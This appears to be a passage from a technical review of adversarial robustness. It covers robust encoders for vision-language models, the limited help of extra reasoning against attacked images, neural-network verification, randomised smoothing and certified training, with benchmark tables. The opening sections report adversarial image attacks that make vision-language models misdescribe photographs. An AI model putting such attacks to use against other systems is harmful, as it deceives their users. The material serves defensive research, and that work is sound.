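|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FARE | Encoder only, light fine-tuning at 2/255 | 23.0% | 9.1% |
| Delta2 | Encoder from the start and the whole model's visual training, at 8/255 | 61.0% | 32.4% |

A robust encoder passes some protection on to the larger model, even when the attack limit is twice the one used to train the encoder. Delta2 does much better, but it differs from FARE in the amount of data, the attack limit and which parts of the model are trained, so we can't tell from the table which difference matters most.

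Robust encoders are also less accurate on unaltered images. On 200 unaltered photographs with 30 possible answers each, the original model scored 69.5%, FARE 61.5% and Delta2 62.0%. On attacked versions of the same photographs, the original model scored 38.0%, FARE 56.0% and Delta2 62.0%. The attacks were generated using other models, with a bound of 16/255, so they are weaker than attacks designed for the model under test. Size alone did not protect models against these attacks. Models with 72 and 90 billion weights but no adversarial training scored 13.0% and 27.0% on a harder version of the test with 1,000 possible answers.

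### Extra computation at inference

OpenAI researchers found that longer reasoning before answering made a model much harder to fool with text but helped far less with images. McDonald and colleagues report that attacked photographs still fooled the model 39% of the time at the highest reasoning setting, down from 46%. Reasoning can't recover information the encoder has already lost. In one of their examples, the original LLaVA described an attacked photograph of a water bird as a person swimming, and a stronger language model working from that description had no way to tell that it showed a bird.

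They propose that extra computation helps more when a model is already robust. To test this, they let the models write out their reasoning about the 200 attacked photographs. The gain was 6.5 points for the original LLaVA, 9.5 for FARE and 11.0 for Delta2. Only the gains for FARE and Delta2 met the study's threshold for statistical significance. But with 200 photographs, a difference of three or four points between models could easily be chance. The two large models gained 0.5 and 5.0 points, which fits the proposal better.

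In another experiment, the attacker tried to make each model give a false answer about an object's colour, shape or texture, for example by calling a ball a cube. The researchers added a correct description to the prompt, told the model to trust it over the picture, and repeated it up to five times. At 64/255, this raised the average number of PGD steps needed from 6.2 to 7.4 for the original model, from 6.7 to 9.2 for FARE, and from 25.4 to 63.2 for Delta2. The extra steps slow an attack but do not stop an attacker with enough compute. In the ball example, the attack on Delta2 succeeded by making the ball look like a cube.

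The researchers then fine-tuned the encoder of InternVL 3.5, a model trained to reason at length, with a version of FARE. Thousands of words of reasoning improved the model's accuracy on attacked photographs only after this fine-tuning. Versions fine-tuned at a limit of 4/255 were more accurate under attack before any reasoning than versions fine-tuned at larger limits, but they were less accurate on clean photographs and gained less from reasoning. The researchers suggest that training had already achieved most of the possible gain. Some robustness in the encoder therefore seems necessary for reasoning to help, but further robustness can reduce how much it helps.

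## Why surviving attacks is not a proof

A single adversarial example inside the ball around an image proves that the network is not robust on that image, but a failed attack proves only that the network correctly classifies the images the attack tried. Even a trillion attempts would cover practically none of the ball of radius 8/255 around a CIFAR-10 image.

The images an attack doesn't try can matter a great deal. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, attacked an MNIST network with 40 steps of PGD at ε = 0.3 and measured 92.05% accuracy. They then ran a verifier, a program that tries to prove that a network's answer cannot change anywhere in a given ball. It proved 80.68% of the test images safe, and the adversarial examples it found showed that the true worst-case accuracy was at most 81.70%. PGD had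 therefore missed adversarial examples for more than a tenth of the test images. The error was smaller on photographs. For one of their CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255, PGD measured 51.58% accuracy, and the verifier showed that the true figure was at most 50.23%.

### Bounds on every neuron

A verifier can't test the images one by one either, so it calculates with ranges. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, starts from the range of each input and works out, layer by layer, a range that must contain each neuron's value. It then calculates a lower bound on the correct label's score minus the score of each wrong label. If all these bounds are above zero, no image in the ball can change the answer.

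Take a tiny network with two inputs, each between −1 and 1, whose lead is

2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so its output lies between 0 and 2, and the lead does too. This proves that the lead is not negative for any of the infinitely many inputs. The lower bound is exact, because the lead is 0 when both inputs are 1.

Ranges become too wide when the same input reaches a neuron by two routes. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, one input x lies between 0 and 1, and the output is

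ReLU(x + 2) + ReLU(−x + 2)

The first term lies between 2 and 3 and the second between 1 and 2, so interval arithmetic puts the output between 3 and 5. But both terms are always positive and x cancels, so the output is always 4. The computed range is too wide because interval arithmetic lets x be 1 in the first term and 0 in the second. If the lead were this output minus 3.5, it would always be 0.5, but the computed range would be −0.5 to 1.5, which doesn't prove that the lead is always positive.

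These errors build up with depth. A neuron is active if its input stays positive throughout the ball, inactive if it never rises above zero, and unstable if it is positive at some points and not at others. On one of Xiao and colleagues' MNIST networks, interval arithmetic gave the correct number of unstable neurons in the first layer, about 61 per image. In the third layer it gave 70, while an exact calculation gave 32.

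Better verifiers bound each neuron with linear formulas instead of plain ranges, so that terms like x and −x can cancel. This loses nothing at active and inactive neurons, where ReLU is already linear. At an unstable neuron whose input z ranges from l to u, the verifier has to use an approximation, usually the straight line

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

If z ranges from −1 to 1, this line allows an output of 0.5 at z = 0, where the true output is 0. If z ranges from −2 to 2, it allows 1. Unstable neurons with wide ranges therefore loosen a proof's bounds the most.

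### Splitting into cases

When the bounds are too loose, the verifier can choose an unstable neuron and treat its active and inactive states as separate cases. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the lead is

1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

Each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic puts the lead between −0.5 and 1.5. If x is at least 0, the second ReLU is zero and the lead is between 0.5 and 1.5. If x is at most 0, the first ReLU is zero and the lead has the same range. The two cases cover every input, so the lead is always positive. Tighter bounds generally reduce the number of splits needed. Here, straight-line bounds would have proved the lead positive without a split, because the two lines add up to exactly 1.

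Repeating this step is called branch and bound. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, describe how α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, handles one image:

1. Run an ordinary attack, and stop if it finds an adversarial example.
2. Compute bounds for the whole network, and stop if they prove the image safe.
3. Otherwise, split an unstable neuron into two cases and compute new bounds for each.
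4. Discard the cases that the new bounds prove, and split the others again.
5. Stop when no cases remain, when a counterexample turns up or when time runs out.

Once the method has split every unstable neuron, the network is linear within each case, so it can be checked exactly. With unlimited time, the method would therefore find a proof or a counterexample for every image. In practice, verifiers sometimes run out of time first and report "unknown".

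The number of cases can double with each split. An image with 360 unstable neurons, the average for one of Xiao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, has up to 10¹⁰⁸ combinations of active and inactive states. Good bounds often rule out most of these early, but not always. Xiao and colleagues credit Katz and colleagues (2017) with proving that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed adversarial example can be checked quickly by running the network on it, but finding one or ruling one out is hard. This is a worst-case result, so particular networks can still be easy to verify.

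### Why adversarially trained networks resist proof

Adversarial training lowers the loss on the images an attack finds. That loss has no term that keeps the verifier's ranges narrow or stops neurons from switching on and off within the ball. A network could therefore classify every image in the ball correctly and still have hundreds of such unstable neurons.

Xiao and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network had about 1,518 unstable neurons per image at ε = 0.1. Its accuracy under PGD was 95.04%, but a verifier given up to an hour per image proved only 19 of the first 100 images safe.

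The mismatch can be even larger on CIFAR-10. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, trained three networks against attacks of 2/255 and gave the verifier five minutes per image:

| Network | Clean | PGD-100 | Proved safe | Unstable neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-B | 80.13% | 63.00% | 36.7% | 16.7% |
| ConvBig | 86.76% | 73.98% | 1.5% | 17.8% |
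| ConvHuge | 89.56% | 74.06% | 0.2% | 17.3% |

ConvHuge, with 17 million weights, does best under attack, yet the verifier can prove almost nothing about it. The share of unstable neurons is nearly the same in all three networks, so the larger ones have many more neurons to split. CTBench, a benchmark for methods that train networks to be provable, also reports certified accuracy near zero for PGD training.

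Larger balls make more neurons unstable. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, trained an MNIST network of 1.9 million weights with PGD at ε = 0.3, then tested it at three limits, with two minutes per image for the verifier:

| ε | PGD-100 | Proved safe | Stable neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97.6% | 87.8% | 69.3% |
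| 0.2 | 95.5% | 0.2% | 10.0% |
| 0.3 | 91.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When ε rose from 0.1 to 0.2, accuracy under attack fell by two points, while the share of images proved robust fell from most of them to almost none. A low proved share is therefore no evidence that an attack would succeed. The 95.5% accuracy under attack also isn't evidence of safety across the whole ball, so this network's true worst-case accuracy at ε = 0.2 could be anywhere between 0.2% and 95.5%.

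### Training that makes verification easier

Xiao and colleagues kept adversarial training and added terms that help the verifier. A penalty on the size of the weights, followed by the removal of very small weights, raised the proved share on MNIST at ε = 0.1 from 19% to 89.13%, with only two minutes per image. They then removed ReLUs that were almost always on or almost always off, and added a penalty for each remaining neuron:

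−tanh(1 + u × l)

The penalty is close to −1 for a neuron whose input ranges from 1 to 3, because both bounds have the same sign, and close to +1 for one whose input ranges from −2 to 2. Training therefore pushes both bounds to the same side of zero. The final network had 101 unstable neurons per image instead of 1,518, and the verifier proved 94.33% of the test images safe.

The method was less successful on CIFAR-10. At 8/255, Xiao and colleagues compared networks trained with and without the penalty:

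| | Clean | PGD | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 50.69% | 31.28% | 7.09% |
| With the penalty | 40.45% | 26.78% | 20.27% |

The second network isn't necessarily more robust, even though its proved share is nearly three times as large. The verifier's proofs and the adversarial examples it found put the second network's true worst-case accuracy between 20.27% and 22.74%. The first network's could be anywhere from 7.09% to 31.28%, so the first may well be more robust.

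Liu and colleagues encourage stable neurons without computing bounds during training. They search for an altered image that changes the pattern of values in the hidden layers as much as possible, and add a penalty for that change to the training loss. Combining this with PGD training raised the share of images proved safe at ε = 0.2 from 0.2% to 83.4% for the 1.9-million-weight MNIST design. Clean accuracy fell by 0.4 points, and accuracy under PGD rose by the same amount. At ε = 0.3, the verifier could still prove only 4.4% of the images safe. Smaller MNIST networks lost several points of both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack.

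Han and Kim make some neurons linear, building on an earlier method called linearity grafting. They start from an adversarially trained network, find the unstable neurons whose wide ranges most influence the next layer, and replace their ReLUs with straight lines, which need no approximation. They then continue adversarial training with an added loss that discourages instability in the other neurons. For ConvHuge at 2/255, the proved share rose from 0.2% to 51.4%, but clean accuracy fell from 89.56% to 68.86% and accuracy under PGD from 74.06% to 55.80%. CNN-B was easier to verify from the start. Its proved share rose from 36.7% to 52.0%, while its clean accuracy fell by nine points.

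### How far verifiers get at 2/255

Better verifiers can also prove more about a network without changing it. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, introduced BICCOS, a method that reuses what the verifier learns from each finished case. Suppose the verifier has proved the image safe whenever neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive. Any remaining adversarial example must make at least one of them active. Writing z = 1 for an active neuron and z = 0 for an inactive one, BICCOS adds the rule

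z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1

to all the other cases. The approximate problem also allows in-between values, such as 0.3 for both neurons, and the rule excludes these. BICCOS also checks whether the proof needed both neurons. If neuron 1 alone was enough, the rule becomes z₁ = 1, which rules out far more.

Zhou and colleagues tested BICCOS on small adversarially trained networks, with up to 200 seconds per image. ERAN and β-CROWN are earlier verification methods, and the last column gives the upper bound from attacks:

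| Network | ε | ERAN | β-CROWN | BICCOS | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 0.3 | 44.5% | 71.0% | 75.5% | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 2/255 | 41.5% | 45.5% | 49.0% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv-4 | 2/255 | 53.5% | 56.0% | 62.0% | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 2/255 | 38.0% | 47.5% | 54.5% | 65.0% |

The weights are the same in every column, so the improvement comes entirely from the verifiers. On the MNIST network, a simpler version of BICCOS reached 76.5%, which matches the upper bound. That settles the worst-case accuracy on the test images used and shows that about a third of those images were safe even though ERAN could not prove it. On the smaller CIFAR-10 network, CNN-A-Adv, only one percentage point remains unsettled. For the larger CNN-B-Adv, 10.5 points remain, and nobody knows how many of those images have an adversarial example.

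These results depend partly on the hardware and settings. When *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) reran BICCOS on CNN-B-Adv, BICCOS proved 51.0% of the images safe instead of 54.5%. *Clip-and-Verify* also shrinks the ball during the search. Suppose a bound shows that the lead is at least x₁ + 0.5, where x₁ lies between −1 and 1. The image is then safe wherever x₁ is above −0.5, so the verifier needs to search only the lowest quarter of the range, and the smaller range tightens the bounds on every neuron. With this addition, the share of images proved safe rose to 51.5% on CNN-B-Adv. It stayed at 48.5% on CNN-A-Adv, but the verifier needed less time per image.

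In July 2026, Davis and colleagues improved the choice of which neuron to split. For the first few splits, their method tries pairs of successive splits on 15 candidate neurons before choosing one. On CNN-B-Adv, α,β-CROWN settled the same 93 of 200 cases, by proof or counterexample, with this method as with its usual rule. Proofs that needed branching took 16.5 seconds on average instead of 19.8. BICCOS proved more than 93 images safe, so the experiment is useful for comparing splitting rules but doesn't set a record.

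Another advance concerns ℓ2 attacks. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the boxes around a layer's possible values with shapes that fit those values more closely. This raised verified accuracy by 17% to 57.5% on five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Chiu and colleagues consider bound-based verification already highly effective against ℓ∞ attacks, but note that it usually gets worse as the radius grows, because the number of unstable neurons rises rapidly. The CIFAR-10 results above are for a limit of 2/255, a quarter of the standard one. At 8/255, Han and Kim's best version of CNN-B had a proved share of 21.4% and a clean accuracy of 49.81%.

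The leading robust networks are also far larger than any of these. *Clip-and-Verify* includes results for a vision transformer with about 76,000 weights, while the top network on RobustBench has 366 million.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing does not use bounds on neurons, so it works with networks of any size. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them, and returns the most common answer. The guarantee applies only to that answer, not to the one the network gives when it classifies an image once. Han and Kim describe the guarantee as probabilistic because the method estimates how often each answer occurs from a limited number of copies.

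It works because moving the image also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies around it. If the noise is much larger than the move, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and the vote can't change much. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and a share p of the noisy copies get the correct label. After a move of straight-line distance R, the share is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ)

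where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The correct label keeps its majority as long as R is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p). For example, with σ = 0.5 and p = 97.7%, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2 and the guarantee reaches a distance of 1.

This is an ℓ2 guarantee, so to cover a whole ℓ∞ ball it has to reach the ball's corners. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the radius must be 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74, which is 3.5 times the usual ℓ2 limit. An ℓ2 ball that large also contains changes that the ℓ∞ limit forbids, such as turning one black pixel completely white, so the classifier has to withstand much more than an ℓ∞ guarantee requires.

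With σ = 0.5, a radius of 1.74 requires the classifier to label 99.975% of the noisy copies correctly. Establishing this with 99.9% confidence takes about 27,000 copies, even if all of them get the right label. With σ = 0.25, no more than about two copies in a trillion may be mislabelled. With σ = 1, the requirement falls to 95.9%, but the noise is as large as the full range from black to white, and little of a 32-by-32 photograph remains recognisable.

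Smoothing is more practical at 2/255, where the required ℓ2 radius is only 0.43 and noise of σ = 0.25 needs the same 95.9%. Larger images require a larger ℓ2 radius for the same ℓ∞ limit. An ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values needs a radius of 6.1 to cover the standard limit of 4/255, although that limit is half the one for CIFAR-10.

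## Training for a guarantee and what it costs

Certified training makes a network easier to verify by including the verifier's ranges in the training loss. A verifier can then prove the network safe on many images, but the network misclassifies more unaltered images. So far, the approach works well only on small networks.

### A loss computed from intervals

Adversarial training lowers a lower bound on the worst-case loss, while certified training lowers an upper bound. The usual way to compute the upper bound is interval bound propagation (IBP), the interval arithmetic that simple verifiers use. For a layer with weights W and offsets b, IBP tracks the centre and half-width of each range:

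new centre = W × centre + b

new half-width = |W| × half-width

A ReLU then replaces any negative end of a range with zero. Training computes the cross-entropy loss from the resulting lower bounds on the correct label's leads over the other labels, instead of from the actual leads.

Suppose that in a two-class network the correct label leads by 3 on the clean image and by 1 on the worst image an attack finds, while IBP proves only that the lead never drops below −1. The corresponding losses are 0.05, 0.31 and 1.31, so the true worst-case loss is between 0.31 and 1.31. If training brings the IBP loss below 0.69, the lead is guaranteed to be positive throughout the ball, so no perturbation within it can change the prediction.

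IBP takes about as much computation as two forward passes, but its ranges widen quickly. Each linear layer computes the half-width of a range from the absolute values of its weights, so weights of opposite sign can't cancel there as they can in the centre. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) found in *Certified Training* that most linear layers multiply the width by between 10 and 100, far more than the ReLU layers shrink it. The ranges therefore grow exponentially with depth, and training can lower the loss only by finding weights that keep them narrow. Training usually starts with ε at zero and raises it slowly so that the network can adapt.

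This adaptation greatly reduces the number of unstable neurons. Using interval arithmetic on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Müller and colleagues found that 65.5% of neurons were unstable in a PGD-trained network and 1.18% in an IBP-trained one. The IBP network also used less of its capacity, with 26.2% of its neurons active on a typical image, compared with 36.5% in the PGD network.

### Why tighter bounds often train worse networks

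Tighter bounds are closer to the true worst case, so they ought to train better networks. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, found the opposite. They trained one small MNIST network at ε = 0.3 with five kinds of bound, and used the same bound afterwards for the proofs. The tightness score reflects how much each bound can prove about an ordinary network, and higher is tighter:

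| Bound | Tightness | Proved safe after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

hBox's bounds are never looser than IBP's, so on any given network hBox can prove safe every image that IBP can. With perfect optimisation, training with hBox would do at least as well as training with IBP. Gradient descent must therefore be finding worse weights with the tighter bounds, and Jovanović and colleagues identified two likely reasons.

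One is that some tight bounds jump. Take an input x between −1 and 1 and a network with a single weight w, whose output is

ReLU(x + w) + 1

For any w between −1 and 1, the smallest possible output is 1, and IBP's lower bound is exactly 1. CROWN bounds an unstable ReLU from below with one of two lines, zero or the ReLU's input, whichever fits the range better. When w is just below zero, CROWN uses the zero line and its bound is also 1. When w is just above zero, it switches to the other line, and the bound drops to about 0. A large network has many such drops, and the gradient does not indicate when one is near.

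The other reason is that some tight bounds depend on the weights in such a complicated way that gradient descent can easily get stuck. If the first layer's weights move along a straight line, each IBP bound traces a series of straight segments. A DeepZ bound is instead a ratio of two polynomials, whose degree can reach 60,000 in a network with three layers of 100 neurons.

All four of the tighter bounds in the table have at least one of these defects. This correlation covers only five bounds, but Jovanović and colleagues also tried to repair the defects one at a time. Each repair tended to make something else worse, and no repaired version beat IBP. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) instead smooths the loss to make training with tight bounds easier. A 2025 benchmark still found IBP the most effective bound for training.

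IBP's looseness also matters less as training goes on, because training changes the network in ways that make the interval bounds tighter. Müller and colleagues found that on a network trained purely with IBP, a much stronger verifier could prove hardly more than interval arithmetic could. This tightening lowers accuracy, because the network loses any computation that interval arithmetic can't bound tightly.

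### Small boxes and mixed losses

Newer methods combine the IBP loss with an attack. SABR, which Müller and colleagues introduced, applies IBP to a small box instead of the whole ball:

1. Run PGD to find an image with high loss.
2. Choose a box of radius λε around that image, moving its centre if necessary so that the whole box stays inside the ball.
3. Compute the IBP loss over the box and update the weights.

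With λ = 1, the box is the whole ball and SABR is ordinary IBP training. As λ approaches 0, SABR becomes adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Müller and colleagues used λ = 0.05 in several of their experiments, which gives the box a radius of 0.1/255. The gradient of the SABR loss pointed in much the same direction as the gradient of the loss on clean images, with a cosine of 0.81 between them, compared with 0.56 for IBP training.

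MTL-IBP is simpler still. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, took a weighted average of the two losses:

loss = (1 − τ) × loss on the attacked image + τ × IBP loss

In the two-class example, τ = 0.1 gives 0.9 × 0.31 + 0.1 × 1.31, or about 0.41. Several losses with a single setting that moves smoothly from pure adversarial training to pure IBP did about equally well, so having such a setting seems to be the main requirement. A mixture closer to the true worst-case loss did not always produce a better network.

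The SABR and MTL-IBP losses can be lower than the worst-case loss, so a low loss doesn't prove that the network is robust. The guarantee still comes from running a verifier on the finished network, but the verifier matters more. When Müller and colleagues reduced λ, interval arithmetic could soon verify few inputs. A verifier that splits neurons into cases could at first verify more inputs than before, because the network was more accurate, but it also failed when λ became too small.

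### CTBench

Papers on certified training often compare new methods with old published figures, obtained with different training schedules and verifiers. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, put the main methods into one code base, tuned each of them and trained them all on the same seven-layer network, CNN7. They also fixed errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation. EDAC in the table below is a newer form of adversarial training. The results are for CIFAR-10, where ordinary training gives this network 91.27% clean accuracy:

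| Training | Clean, 2/255 | Robust, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% | 78.71% | 35.93% | about 0% |
| EDAC | 89.18% | 72.42% | about 0% | 78.95% | 42.48% | about 0% |
| IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 65.56% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 36.11% | 35.34% |
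| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |

At 8/255, the MTL-IBP network withstands attacks about as well as the PGD-trained one, and the verifier can prove nearly all of that robustness, leaving only 61 of the 10,000 test images unsettled. The PGD network's true worst-case accuracy is at most half a point higher than the accuracy proved for MTL-IBP, and it could be far lower. In exchange for this guarantee, MTL-IBP loses 24 points of clean accuracy.

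At 2/255, PGD training is ahead by 4.7 points in robust accuracy and by almost ten in clean accuracy. The gaps are similar on Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, where PGD training gives 46.78% clean and 33.16% robust accuracy, while MTL-IBP gives 35.97% clean, 28.49% robust and 27.73% certified accuracy.

Training for a guarantee reduces accuracy much less on MNIST. At ε = 0.3, TAPS, which uses IBP for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest, achieved the best certified accuracy, 93.95%. The TAPS network had 98.56% clean accuracy, less than a point below the PGD-trained network, and its robust accuracy was slightly higher.

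The near-zero entries for adversarial training are less precise than they look, because Mao and colleagues ran the verifier on only the first ten test images. With 1,000 seconds for each image, it proved none of them safe. If it could prove 10% of all the images safe, it would still fail on all ten in a random sample 35% of the time. Even 25% would be hard to rule out. Han and Kim's results for large adversarially trained networks suggest that the true shares for CNN7 are low, but ten images are too few to show that they are near zero.

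Fair tuning also reduced the differences among the certified methods. At 8/255, MTL-IBP leads plain IBP by only 0.13 points in certified accuracy, although its clean accuracy is 5.8 points higher. The methods also fail on many of the same images. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, there were 452 of the 10,000 test images on which the verifier could not prove any of the six methods' networks safe. If the failures were independent, there should have been no such images.

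### Why the near-tie does not make the methods equal

The 35.93% for PGD training at 8/255 is a weak baseline. EDAC reaches 42.48% on the same network, 6.5 points above MTL-IBP. De Palma and colleagues' *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* also reports 40.14% accuracy under AutoAttack for a seven-layer network of this design, trained with ten-step PGD on a different schedule. Adversarial training can beat certified training in robust accuracy by four to six points even on a network chosen to suit IBP.

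The gap is far wider on larger networks. The RobustBench leader, a much larger network trained with synthetic images, has 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255. Without a proof, its worst-case accuracy could be below 35%, but that seems unlikely, because when verifiers have settled nearly every image for a small adversarially trained network, the true worst-case accuracy has usually been close to what strong attacks measured.

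Certified training has not benefited from larger networks in the same way. CNN7 is still the standard test network, mainly because IBP's ranges grow with every layer. De Palma and colleagues found that, before training, an 18-layer residual network had an IBP loss more than ten billion times that of their seven-layer network. They could not train the larger network with pure IBP on the usual short schedule.

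ImageNet shows the same gap. In 2023, the paper that introduced MTL-IBP gave the best robust accuracy as 57.70% for changes of 4/255. The best certified accuracy was 9.54%, and that was for changes of 1/255 on downscaled images. Adversarial training has since reached 71.0% robust accuracy at 4/255.

### Using certified training to prevent catastrophic overfitting

Certified training can also help when no proof is needed. Single-step adversarial training tends to collapse when the loss surface stops being nearly linear inside the ball. De Palma and colleagues noticed that networks trained with more attack steps, which do not collapse, also have lower IBP losses, so they tested whether adding IBP to single-step training would prevent the collapse.

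They tried MTL-IBP and two other methods. Exp-IBP multiplies the two losses instead of adding them:

loss = (loss on the attacked image)^(1−α) × (IBP loss)^α

ForwAbs adds a penalty to the attack loss for wide output ranges. To compute the penalty, it removes the ReLUs, replaces every weight with its absolute value, and passes the width of the ball through the network. The resulting output width is never smaller than IBP's, and computing it takes only one forward pass.

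With an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, all three methods prevented the collapse of plain FGSM training at both 8/255 and 24/255. They also prevented the collapse of N-FGSM, the variant with larger random noise, at 20/255 and 24/255. At 24/255, they produced more robust models than five-step PGD training and took less time. But with the same settings, they considerably reduced robustness at 12/255, where N-FGSM did not collapse without them. The researchers had tuned the settings for 24/255, and a weaker penalty would have reduced robustness less at 12/255.

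The seven-layer network with a longer schedule suited certified training better. These are accuracies under AutoAttack, averaged over five runs:

| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.76% | 7.13% | 0.23% | 0.02% |
| N-FGSM with ForwAbs | 37.92% | 17.61% | 14.39% | 4.31% |
| IBP alone | 29.43% | 21.72% | 16.73% | 3.78% |
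| Five-step PGD | 37.32% | 18.19% | 11.47% | 5.52% |
| Ten-step PGD | 40.14% | 21.13% | 15.14% | 6.15% |

At a perturbation size of 24/255 on CIFAR-10, IBP alone beats ten-step PGD without using any attack in training. At 16/255, its lead is within the variation between runs, and at 8/255 it is almost 11 points behind. Exp-IBP beats five-step PGD at all three sizes on CIFAR-10. On a five-layer network with a shorter training schedule, Exp-IBP also matches ten-step PGD at 24/255.

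The successes therefore mostly involve shallow networks, large perturbations and an easy dataset. On CIFAR-100, no certified method matched multi-step training on any network. On SVHN, adding MTL-IBP at 12/255 seemed to cause a collapse that N-FGSM alone avoided. De Palma and colleagues attribute this to the huge IBP losses of deeper networks, which make a simple weighted sum very hard to tune. The best result at 24/255 is also of little practical use, since random guessing would give 10%.

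### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Adversarially trained networks are more accurate than certified ones of the same design, so two methods from 2026 use them as teachers. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, start from MTL-IBP and replace the label in the attack term with the teacher's prediction. Their loss, AD-CERT, is

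(1 − α) × KL(teacher on x ‖ student on x′) + α × IBP loss

where x is the clean image and x′ is the image that PGD finds against the student. The teacher affects only the first term, and the IBP term still uses the true label.

With an ordinary label, the attack loss keeps falling as the correct class's score rises further above the others, so training keeps widening the gap. A teacher's prediction limits that gap. If the teacher gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 5%, the student matches it when the cat score exceeds the dog score by log(90/5), or about 2.9. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother and easier to combine with IBP.

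They trained teachers and students with the CNN7 design:

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| AD-CERT student, 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| Teacher, 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| AD-CERT student, 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The near-zero figures are again based on ten images. The student keeps most of the teacher's robustness, but at 8/255 it loses almost 20 points of clean accuracy. AD-CERT's certified accuracy is higher than that of MTL-IBP in CTBench by only 0.7 points at 2/255 and 0.4 at 8/255, so using a teacher does little to reduce the accuracy given up for a guarantee.

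*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduces the other method, CC-DIST. It trains the student to reproduce the teacher's internal features, and uses both an attacked image and IBP ranges to measure how far the student's features could stray from them. At 2/255, its clean accuracy is 81.55%, 2.3 points above AD-CERT's, and its certified accuracy is 64.60%, half a point below. When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-DIST in their own code, its certified accuracy was 59.80%, 5.4 points below AD-CERT's. But they used a different teacher and settings chosen for AD-CERT, so De Palma's figure is probably the fairer comparison.

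At 8/255, neither method matches SortNet, a 2022 network with 54.84% clean and 40.39% certified accuracy. Unlike an ordinary ReLU network, SortNet is designed so that no score can change by more than the largest change to any input value. A prediction is therefore proven robust if the top score leads by more than 2ε. At 2/255, SortNet does much worse than either method, with 67.72% clean and 56.94% certified accuracy.

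### How much of the progress is tuning

Differences of half a point between certified methods may reflect tuning more than the methods themselves. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, object to the usual practice of reporting a single network per method. Every method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so which method scores best can depend on the trade-off each researcher chose. They ran an automated search over the settings of four methods, with 300 trials per benchmark, and kept every network that no other trial beat on both measures.

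The search improved on nearly all the published results, including those in CTBench. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, SABR gained more than a point in both clean and certified accuracy. CROWN-IBP, a 2020 method that mixes IBP with a tighter bound, gained almost six points of clean accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, MTL-IBP gained about two points on both measures. AD-CERT beat the CTBench figures at these small limits, but its lead might disappear against methods tuned this thoroughly.

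At 8/255, the search produced little improvement in certified accuracy, and plain IBP and CROWN-IBP were still among the best methods for higher clean accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger limits has stalled since IBP training began.

They also criticise the common practice of choosing settings by their results on the test images. They did this in their main experiments to keep the comparison fair, then repeated the CIFAR-10 search using a held-out fifth of the training images to choose the settings. The results were worse for every method. Some of the drop may come from training on fewer images, but published certified accuracies probably somewhat overestimate certified accuracy on new images. The proofs still hold for the images tested.

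Verifying the selected MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours, and the same networks still ranked highest. Kaulen and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers aim for networks that are quick to verify, instead of using ever longer time limits to prove a few more images safe.
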